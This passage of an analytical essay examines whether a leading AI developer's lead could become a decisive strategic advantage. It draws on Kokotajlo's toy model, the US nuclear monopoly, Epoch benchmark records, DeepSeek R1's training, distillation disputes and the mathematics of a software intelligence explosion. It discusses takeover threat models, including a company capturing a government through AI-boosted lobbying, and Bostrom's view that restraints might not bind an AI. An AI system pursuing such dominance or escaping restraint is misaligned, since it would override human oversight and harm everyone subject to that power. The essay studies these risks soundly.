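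In the scenario he then described, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff, and some receive huge investments or become state projects. The leader is a year ahead. Spying, sales and leaks cut this lead to six months about halfway through the takeoff, but by then progress is so fast that six months is like 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. That range looks too high. By Kokotajlo's own conversion, six months at 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution is worth 5 to 50 years. The lead would therefore reach the 30 years he thought necessary only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

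### The mistake Kokotajlo found

B can make up A's lead of 24 innovations in about a week, because B gains 110 innovations a month, 100 of them public. After five years of perfect secrecy, A would be 120 innovations ahead, a lead of about a month.

In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo said he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many hidden ideas to stay the same number of months ahead. As far as he could tell, none of the post's critics had noticed the mistake.

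Suppose A starts a year ahead of B, or 1,320 innovations at B's pace, and then research everywhere becomes ten times faster. B now gains 1,100 innovations a month and could close the gap in about five weeks. By Kokotajlo's conversion, the lead A needs for a decisive strategic advantage falls from 30 years to three. But A's actual lead also shrinks by a factor of ten, so A still has only a thirtieth of the lead it needs.

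The outcome changes if innovations speed up further innovation and every project keeps all its discoveries secret. Say A has 1,200 innovations, B has 1,000, and each project's stock grows by 10% a month because its existing ideas help it find new ones. A year later, A has about 3,770 and B about 3,140. The gap has more than tripled, from 200 to almost 630, but B is still just under two months behind. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart as the distance between them grows.

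Under those conditions, a leader keeps its lead in time, while the lead it needs for a decisive strategic advantage gets shorter. A project that started three years ahead could therefore gain that advantage once progress had become ten times faster. Kokotajlo thought it more realistic that some projects would publish. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, he wrote, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The first car gets slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks dramatically.

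So the leader's share of all research matters. Kokotajlo still believed that if a single corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough. As a rough check, suppose A in the toy model makes 50 innovations a month instead of 12, which is 31% of the total, and keeps them all secret. If research everywhere runs ten times faster, A needs about eight years to build up a three-year lead from nothing. If it runs a hundred times faster, A needs a lead of just under four months, which takes about ten months to build up. With A's original 12 innovations a month, these leads would take 165 years and more than 16 years.

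On these numbers, Kokotajlo's revised claim holds for the fastest takeoff he considered and is doubtful for the slowest. The calculation is crude because it treats all innovations as equally useful and A's share as fixed, though that share might grow if A's AI did more and more of its research.

A reader of the review asked whether power might depend on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo replied, "Maybe." The answer would not change these figures. B gains access to the same 39,600 innovations, most of them public, whether it takes 30 years at the old pace or three years at ten times that pace, so in either case A has to hide 39,600 more innovations than B does.

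### What Britain could not keep at home

Kokotajlo had to explain why no country took over the world this way during the Industrial Revolution. He answered that Britain had tried to hoard its technology and failed.

In 1785 Parliament banned the export of tools used in the iron and steel trades and forbade luring skilled workers in those trades abroad, and ten years later it made the law permanent. Other laws protected textile machinery. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for the United States in 1789 and built spinning machines there from memory. As Kokotajlo recalled it, spies and entrepreneurs slipped past customs officers with blueprints and expertise. He was not surprised that a whole country had failed to keep secrets for 30 years, but he thought a single AI project would leak much less.

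A secretive project has fewer people to watch, but Slater's case is still a discouraging precedent for AI companies, because much of what they know is also in the heads of people who can change employers. In the review's version of the toy model, rivals can also discover a hidden idea independently, which reduces the leader's advantage just as a leak would.

Unlike a British mill owner, an AI project also has a finished product that a thief can copy in full. A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run it. *Against racing to AGI* places AI companies at about level 2 or 3 on a security scale whose highest levels are 4 and 5, and judges it very unlikely that they could reach those levels in a few months with quick fixes. If companies cannot stop very well-resourced thieves, a competitor with the skill to use and improve the model can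 catch up by stealing its weights.

In the toy model, such a theft would erase most of A's lead at once, however low its ordinary leak rate. B would not understand everything it had stolen, so A might move ahead again. Bostrom suggested that a rival may need many months to switch to a better approach, even if it can watch the leader closely. One member of Grace's reading group asked why a rival with the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another answered that the rival might have different computing resources, or might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing. These delays would help the leader a lot in a takeoff that lasted months.

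Britain remained a leading industrial power for generations after its secrets got out and, as a reader of Kokotajlo's review pointed out, went on to rule the most populous empire in history. But it always faced other great powers, and it made most of its gains in power at the expense of countries that had not industrialised. An AI developer whose closest competitor is a few months behind has no main rival at a comparable disadvantage.

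### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, a lead of 49 months. Kokotajlo thought the length of this lead supported his argument, because the Soviets had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years. That is good evidence that stolen knowledge is not enough when the thief also has to find uranium and build reactors. It is less relevant to stolen model weights, at least if the thief already owns large data centres.

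In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that during these years, and for some time after, the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to get one. In theory, it could have used its monopoly to bring the world under a single authority. He described two ways of doing so, both proposed at the time.

The first was to build up the nuclear arsenal as fast as possible, then threaten to destroy the industry behind any other country's nuclear programme, and carry out the threat if necessary. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the architects of American nuclear strategy, both advocated threatening or launching a first strike. Russell had campaigned against war before and later campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades.

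The second was to trade the monopoly for a world authority. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, an international agency under the United Nations would have controlled uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology. The United States would have given up its monopoly, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so none of them could block its own punishment. Stalin saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and he rejected the plan despite the American monopoly.

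It is harder to say whether the first strike would have worked. The United States had only a handful of bombs in the first year. A member of Grace's reading group thought it could have attacked Soviet cities with those and quickly made more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a very large part of its territory and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942, and had a good air force and air defences in 1945. Losing a few more cities might have led it to overrun the rest of Europe. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), which disputes Bostrom's view of AI, similarly concludes that the gap between the two countries' capabilities was not big enough for the United States to dominate.

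Bostrom put more weight on the reasons a government has for not trying. States rarely risk everything they have for a chance of gaining more. Leaders cannot be sure what would follow, and members of a group that seizes power must worry that a smaller group within it will take over next. Conquering the world by nuclear war would also have done almost unthinkable harm, even during the monopoly. He thought a much greater technological lead could change this, for instance if a country could disarm all others at the press of a button without hurting anyone. He also thought most of these reasons might not restrain an AI, the case that concerned Kokotajlo most.

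A leading AI developer would be in a worse position than the United States was in 1945, because several countries now have nuclear weapons. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, superintelligent AI could give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. The owner would have to find and disable nearly all of that country's submarines and missiles, or the systems that command them, and being better at most other things would not help much.

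The developer would also have less time. At ten times the speed, 49 months becomes about five months, and at a hundred times, two weeks. A government would have to recognise what it had, choose a policy and carry it out before the monopoly ended. AI might help it plan, but ministers and generals would still have to agree.

### How long leads have lasted

Bostrom compared the lag between the first and second superpowers to develop each of six technologies, including the bomb. The figures are all very approximate.

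| Technology | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 |

Bostrom inferred that the lag between strategically important projects is typically a few months to a few years. By his definitions, a second project would almost never begin a fast takeoff before the first had finished, while several projects would very probably go through a slow takeoff at the same time. He thought either outcome could easily happen in a moderate takeoff, which covers much of what Christiano calls slow, so his survey does not rule out Kokotajlo's conclusion.

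Bostrom's six lags don't give Kokotajlo's argument much support either. If lags stayed this long while progress ran ten times faster, three of the six would meet his three-year requirement. But these lags come from a time of ordinary progress, so his 2021 correction applies to them, and dividing by ten reduces the longest to six months. Kokotajlo also called a one-year gap normal for technology projects today, especially the rare ones with massive funding, whereas half of Bostrom's lags were four months or less.

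All six races were also about hardware. Bostrom suggested that mathematical discoveries might be a closer comparison to AI, since they need no new factories, and gave the example of public-key encryption. Academics discovered two of the main ideas behind it in 1976 and 1978, and it later emerged that British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s. The British kept these ideas secret for several years, as Kokotajlo's leading project would have to do with its own discoveries, but they could not stop others from finding them too.

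Bostrom also argued that projects going through takeoff at the same time need not finish close together. He imagined a takeoff that lasts a year, with two projects six months apart. Each system takes nine months to reach the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than people do, then three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes three months before the follower reaches that first point. He compared them to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the first one goes over the top. As in the motorway example, the lead stays constant in time but grows in capability. Whether it would be decisive depends on how much AI can speed up its own development and whether the follower can copy enough to shorten the six-month gap.

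More recent writers have proposed leads of similar length. In AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. Months could then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. This reasoning doesn't support the same conclusion for a slower takeoff.

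### Coalitions against the leader

Kokotajlo also considered the objection that if one country had hoarded its inventions during the Industrial Revolution, the others could have united and kept their own technology from it. He replied that uniting against a leading AI project would be harder, because he thought AI progress came largely from rare, gifted people talking face to face. Countries can organise a trade embargo without getting their best researchers to share ideas. He added that a successful coalition is itself a project, so one project would still have gained a decisive strategic advantage.

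His second reply amounts to conceding the point about the original leader, since that leader has lost. He recognised part of the difficulty himself, and said it felt less accurate to call the whole world economy a project with a decisive advantage.

Christiano disputed the first reply. He thought computing power, energy, data and other software drove most progress in AI, and that a coalition would look much like the ordinary world economy. Companies already pay to use each other's private innovations. A project that refuses to sell has less money to buy what it needs and falls behind the projects that trade.

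A's lead in the toy model depends on the other projects keeping secrets from each other as well as from A. Suppose a third project, C, also makes ten innovations a month and hides them. If B and C share their secrets with each other and don't discover the same things, each gains 120 innovations a month while A gains 112, so the two smaller projects overtake A.

Kokotajlo thought that a large coalition would leak more to the leader than the leader would leak to it, because the coalition would have so many members. He also observed that the second to tenth most powerful countries could usually defeat the most powerful one together, but that they seldom join forces. He expected two or three alliances of roughly equal strength. He suggested that a government could fund its own secret project by taxing the whole AI industry, so that the project would grow along with the industry.

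That last suggestion may be the most realistic way to defend his argument, but it changes who gains. In the same exchange, Christiano said it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would happen over shorter periods as progress accelerated. He doubted that a company could do it. In the review, Kokotajlo answered that he was imagining a company taking over the American government from within, through lobbying and activism made more effective by AI, "and maybe some skullduggery", rather than fighting a war against the United States. A company could attempt that with a much shorter lead than it would need to defeat a country's army, provided its rivals were not using equally good systems to lobby the same officials.

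## How GPT-4 and o1 lost their leads

OpenAI's leads with GPT-4 and o1 are closer precedents for an AI company than warships or atomic bombs. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it stayed ahead of every other public model for about a year. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed the o1 models, which introduced a new way of training. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave away a model that was nearly as good.

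### One scale for old and new models

Models from different years are hard to compare by their test scores, because old tests become too easy to separate a good model from a better one and few people run new tests on old models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, addresses this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which is similar to the one examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

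Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how much a few extra points of capability raise that score. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model five points above the difficulty should score about 60%. On the older ARC-AGI puzzles, which have a slope of 0.21, a model with the same margin should score about 74%.

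Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the benchmark results alone, assuming nothing about a model's age, maker or computing power. It fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

### A year at the top for GPT-4

GPT-4 had no close rival at first. It scores 126.2 in Epoch AI's 2026 table. Google's PaLM 2, released two months later, scores about 11 points less, and Anthropic's Claude 2, from July 2023, scores about 7 points less. These early scores are rough, but the gap was closing.

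In March 2024 the programmer Simon Willison listed three competitors to GPT-4 that had appeared within three weeks: Google's Gemini 1.5, Mistral Large and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. He thought Mistral Large might not quite outperform GPT-4 but was clearly in the same class.

Epoch AI counts GPT-4's lead as 352 days, ending when Claude 3 Opus took the top position on its index with a score of 126.5. Opus was only 0.3 points ahead, which is worth less than two percentage points even on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI. The two models' margins of error overlap almost completely, so the end of GPT-4's lead can't be dated that precisely. The first model with a fairly clear advantage over GPT-4 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, whose score of 130 is at about the top of GPT-4's 90% interval. By that stricter standard, GPT-4's lead lasted 15 months.

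OpenAI did not release anything much better during that time either. GPT-4 Turbo, its main update of late 2023, scores almost the same as the original GPT-4. The level competitors had to match therefore barely changed, which makes GPT-4's long lead weaker evidence of how hard it was to catch.

### Seventeen leaders in 28 months

Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models that topped the index between February 2024 and June 2026. They stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks, and none stayed for 100 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes today's top models as barely lasting seven weeks.

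That understates the leading company's position, because a company also ends its own model's lead whenever it releases a better one. In Epoch's later table, only nine of the 17 changes moved the lead from one company to another. OpenAI led for about four-fifths of the time from the release of Claude 3 Opus to that of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, including three unbroken stretches of about six to seven months each.

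Many of the changes in the lead were also too small to mean much. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about two points every seven weeks. The scores of most recent models are uncertain by at least that much in either direction. Epoch says several leads would lengthen moderately if it counted only statistically significant changes. The order of the scores can also change when Epoch updates its data. Claude Fable 5 was slightly behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in one edition and slightly ahead in the next.

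The lead changed hands at a similar pace on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, but different models held it. According to *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (2026), an article about shrinking leads on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the top model there changed 21 times in 39 months. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led longest, for five months, but it led Epoch's index for only about three weeks. The article also cites Stanford's AI Index, which found the top four companies within 25 Elo points of each other. With a 25-point gap, users would prefer the first company's model to the fourth's about 54% of the time.

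The lead changed twice more in the autumn of 2026. GPT-6 Astra took first place in September with a score of 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it was still behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave it a record score of 174, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra under a revised version of the index. That five-point lead equals about four months of progress at the recent average rate.

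Anthropic kept that lead for less than four months. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026) covered the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, eight days after Fable 5.2. The blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195* that the new model matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index but trailed it by three points on Artificial Analysis's. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Kan, Megalaa et al., *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026).

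OpenAI could hardly have built GPT-6.2 Astra in eight days, so the model must already have been well advanced when Anthropic set its record. The length of a public lead therefore depends a lot on release dates, and may be a poor measure of how long the follower needed to catch up.

### What o1 added, and how DeepSeek reproduced it

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many responses, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In its launch post, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model.

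The improvement was also large on Epoch's broader measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 130 in the summer of 2024. The preview of o1 scored 135.8 in September, and the full version, released in December, scored 142.7.

OpenAI did not publish o1's training method. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons. In Kokotajlo's terms, OpenAI was trying to hoard an innovation while selling a product that used it.

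DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, with its weights and a paper describing its training. The company began with V3, an ordinary language model it had finished the month before. It gave V3 problems with checkable answers and had the model attempt each one several times. A program compared the mathematical answers with the known solutions and ran the code against tests, so nobody had to grade the reasoning.

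DeepSeek decided how strongly to encourage or discourage each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from them, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

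Reinforcement learning alone raised the model's score on the AIME from 15.6% to 71%. The resulting system, R1-Zero, produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, then combined more reinforcement learning with training on about 800,000 selected answers. In DeepSeek's comparison, R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems and the full o1 solved 79.2%.

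Huxiu's article states that R1 matched o1 after four months. That is fair if the clock starts with the preview, which R1 beat by about four points on Epoch's index. But R1 scored 139.7, three points below the full o1, which had come out less than seven weeks earlier. The first open-weight model to pass the full o1 on the index was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 in July 2025, more than seven months after o1's release. (A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights, so that others can run and modify it.)

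Google ended o1's lead in March 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about two points higher on the index. Epoch AI counts the lead as 98 days, starting on December 17, 2024, when developers got access to the full model. DeepSeek never led the index, but it let any well-equipped laboratory read about and try o1's main advance.

### The $5.6 million that people quote

Many accounts of R1 cite a training cost of about $5.57 million, which DeepSeek calculated by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Huxiu's article compares this figure with outside estimates of GPT-4's cost that are more than ten times as high.

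The figure covers the official training of V3, the model R1 started from, but not R1's own training. It also omits salaries and, according to DeepSeek's V3 report, earlier research and experiments. The comparison with GPT-4 is uneven because V3 came 21 months later, after other laboratories had published many improvements.

When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of the additional training that produced R1 at about $294,000. That figure leaves out failed experiments and staff. Still, a company that already had a good base model and knew what to aim for could add o1's kind of reasoning with very little computing power, while OpenAI had to pay to find out that it would work.

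### How a lead leaks

Kokotajlo's argument depended on how fast a leader's discoveries reach its competitors. In the language-model industry they travel in at least five ways.

Companies publish many of their methods. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind GPT-4 and nearly all its competitors, in a public paper in 2017. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish far less about how they train their best models, so the claim in Huxiu's article that the industry has almost no secrets is too strong for them. The article bases that claim on the main designs coming from papers and on technical reports becoming more detailed. DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese developers do often describe their methods in detail, and anyone can use what they publish, including the American leaders.

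Researchers also change employers. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, where several helped build GPT-3. Three years after its founding, the company released the model that overtook GPT-4. No one can say how much the founders' earlier experience contributed, but no patent or export ban stopped them from using what they knew, whereas Britain had tried by law to stop Samuel Slater from taking his knowledge abroad.

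A follower can buy computing power, though not on equal terms. Bogaart and colleagues reported that 72% of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. American export controls account for part of that difference, although trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A Chinese developer may know exactly how to reproduce a leading model and still have to wait for the chips.

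A product launch shows competitors that an approach works, even if the company publishes no details. Once OpenAI had shown that a model could reason its way to much better answers, competitors could invest in the idea without fearing that it was a dead end. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) described a repeated cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance and sells it, then others work out what it did and close the gap. A developer can avoid revealing what works only by keeping its system off the market and its results secret, which means giving up the revenue.

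The last route is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Competitors can use the answers that the leader sells to train their own models. DeepSeek compared this method with direct reinforcement learning in its R1 paper. A medium-sized Qwen model scored 47% on the AIME after reinforcement learning and 72.6% when trained on R1's answers instead, which was also much cheaper.

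### The distillation dispute of 2026

Companies commonly distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's models without permission.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later wrote that it had not done so deliberately, but that V3's training data included web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models. OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it through the ordinary service. Training on OpenAI's outputs may have helped with V3, but it is unlikely to be the main explanation for R1.

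Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic based this on account records, network addresses and patterns in the requests, which outsiders cannot check. Even if the count is right, it does not show how much of the companies' models' ability came from Claude's answers.

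The argument resumed in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model. Anthropic accused the company of training it by distilling Claude, which Anthropic called theft. According to Huxiu, Moonshot had denied this the day before Anthropic named it. Moonshot attributed the improvement to its own design, whose core techniques it had already described publicly.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia published an open letter the same month that defended distillation as a legitimate and widely used technique. The letter had 25 signatories at first and 77 within three days, and OpenAI and Google eventually signed it. Nvidia and Anthropic both have obvious financial interests in the matter. Cheaper models increase demand for Nvidia's chips, but customers who can get similar answers elsewhere will not pay high prices for Claude.

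Moonshot's denial and Anthropic's accusation could both be partly right, because a company can design its own model and still train it on another model's answers. If training on Claude's answers explained most of K3's quality, K3 should do better on the kinds of task those answers covered than on unfamiliar ones. Publishing a comparison of K3's results on the two would be more useful than further statements from either company.

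A leader can make distillation harder, but doing so makes its own product somewhat worse. The Decoder reported that Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 extra filters for queries about distillation, hacking, biology and chemistry. When a filter triggers, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but Artificial Analysis found that it happened in about 8% of its test tasks, mainly on science questions. Those tests were legitimate, so some honest customers presumably get worse answers too.

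### How far behind the open-weight models are

Epoch estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. Kimi K3 fits this estimate well. It scored 157.3 in July, a level OpenAI had passed in March with GPT-5.4 Pro. It also trailed Claude Fable 5 by about five points, or roughly four months of progress at the recent rate.

The lag depends on the task and the models being compared. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open or closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The best open models that people could run on their own computers with a consumer graphics card were up to a year behind, according to Epoch AI's review of 2025.

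Some later reports suggested a much smaller gap. In October 2026 Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, wrote that the top Chinese models were only 3% behind American ones, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* gives the scores behind the claim: DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a collection of questions and puzzles, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Lea cautioned that such rankings shift, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

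Converting a 3% difference in scores into a lead in time requires knowing how fast scores are rising. The difference could also shrink because the test has become too easy for the leader. Cloutier and colleagues warn that designers build each benchmark to distinguish the models of its day, and developers then work on it until most good models do well. Comparing all models on one such test makes followers appear to close in on the leader, even if the leader is now far ahead at newer tasks.

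Cloutier and colleagues therefore divided the record into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and chose different benchmarks for each. They found that in each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model. This supports the view that advances leak faster than they used to. But the comparison only covers the first closed model of each era, and the leading company may have released several better ones by the time open models matched it.

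By mid-November the gap appeared to be widening again. Zvi wrote that Artificial Analysis showed a very large difference between open and closed models, and that there was still no open model in Claude Fable's class. Anthropic had released the first Fable model more than five months earlier, so the gap in this case already exceeded the four-month estimate from May.

Even a four-month lag gives the leading company time to earn a lot of money, though OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% in 2025 once Google offered similar performance for less. The lag leaves less time for precautions. Bogaart and colleagues described an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, used published fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A company that withholds its model because of such abilities can delay their spread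 by roughly the length of the lag.

### Sudden jumps on single tests

An average over 50 benchmarks tends to rise smoothly, but the individual abilities it covers may not. In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same standard harness. Most of that rise came after July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

A change that large is hard to predict from Epoch's index, whose top score rose by about seven or eight points between March and September. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the older ARC-AGI puzzles, the formula would predict a rise from 0.5% to less than 3%. The new games must either have a far steeper slope or test something the general index doesn't capture well. Either way, a developer slightly ahead on the index could be far ahead on a particular task.

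Mathematics had a similar jump in 2026, but the leader had a close rival. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier early in the year, and Fable 5 scored 88% in June. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released seven weeks before Fable 5, had already reached about 75%. A developer can therefore make sudden progress and still have close rivals, at least when the rivals are working on the same problem.

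These jumps are better evidence for Yudkowsky's point about thresholds than for a lasting lead. If a company needs only a few weeks with a new ability to gain something permanent, the average time between changes of leader on a general index offers little reassurance. But if it needs a year, the record since GPT-4 suggests that rivals will probably match the ability before the year is over.

### What companies have not released

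All these comparisons cover models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI has no benchmark results of its own for models that companies use only internally. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected users because of its hacking abilities, appears in Epoch's list without a score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that independent testers could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic did not release it publicly either. Fable 5 is a partial substitute, since Anthropic says it has the same base model as Mythos 5.

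A developer's lead can be longer than it looks if it had the model before the public did. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent about seven months testing and adjusting it before releasing it. The public count of 352 days leaves out those months, but it also leaves out however long Anthropic had Claude 3 Opus before selling it, so the two errors partly cancel.

OpenAI probably had a stronger system than o1 throughout the weeks when it appeared to have lost its lead, and it could use that system for its own research. It announced o3 in December 2024, 15 days after releasing the full o1, but did not release it until April 2025. In between, Google took first place on Epoch's index with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When o3 came out, it scored more than two points higher than Google's model. The December version of o3 may have been weaker than the one released in April, and Google may also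 have had a better model that it had not released.

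## Whether AI research done by AI could widen a small lead

A developer that has a strong system before its customers do, as OpenAI had with o3, can use it to help build the next one. If the system helps enough, the next one arrives sooner and helps even more, while a rival a few months behind is still working at the old speed. The near rivals in Christiano's argument would then restrain the leader only briefly, however small its initial lead. This would require AI to keep speeding up AI research, and rivals to be unable to get the same speedup a few months later.

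### The condition for runaway progress

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson examined what might follow once AI can do all the work of AI research. They define a software intelligence explosion as accelerating progress from better software alone, with no additional chips. Software here means algorithms, training methods, data and the programs that let a model use tools.

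Full automation would begin with a large, sudden increase in the number of researchers. Training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so a developer that can train a leading model today could then use the same chips to run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies. Eth and Davidson expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. The copies might be slow at first. If each needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do only as much as a few thousand experts, but better software would soon reduce the computing power each copy needs. As a rough guess, AI software might double in efficiency every one or two months instead of every six.

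That jump happens only once. Whether progress keeps accelerating afterwards depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month. The doublings keep getting shorter, and in theory an infinite number of them would fit into eight months.

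The result depends on a single quantity, the return to software research:

r = doublings of software quality ÷ doublings of all research effort to date

An explosion requires r > 1. Once AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, each doubling of software performance takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If the first takes one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson thought this might be similar to today's yearly progress from software and hardware together. Progress would be slower in later years. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so a first doubling in one month would be followed by doublings in 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

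No real system could continue like that for long, because physical limits would eventually lower r. But nobody knows how close the first fully automated research systems would be to those limits.

### Estimates that fall on both sides of the line

Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing how fast AI software improves with how fast the number of people working on it grows. For language models, they cited an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. The price of running a model of a given quality halved about every 3.6months, though cheaper chips and thinner profit margins accounted for some of the drop. They settled on an estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months. This probably outpaced the growth in research effort, so they concluded that r was probably above 1.

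Counting only people leaves out the chips they use for experiments, whose number has also grown quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes people, the chips used for experiments and the computing power that runs AI researchers in its measure of research effort. It estimates that research effort has roughly tripled each year and that algorithms have also become about three times as efficient each year. These figures put r at about 1, the borderline between progress fizzling out and exploding.

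The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for the basic training of small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. One estimate for the basic training of the largest models is 2.5-fold a year. If research effort triples each year, 2.5-fold growth makes r about 0.8 and tenfold growth makes it about 2.1. An r of 0.8 would mean a fizzle and an r of 2.1 a fast explosion, so current data cannot settle which would happen.

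### Too few chips and too little time

Even a high r might not be enough, because the automated researchers would have to share the existing chips. AI researchers learn what works mainly by training models and testing them. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and experiments took up the rest. If a developer gained a million researchers but no more chips, most of those researchers would be left waiting for results.

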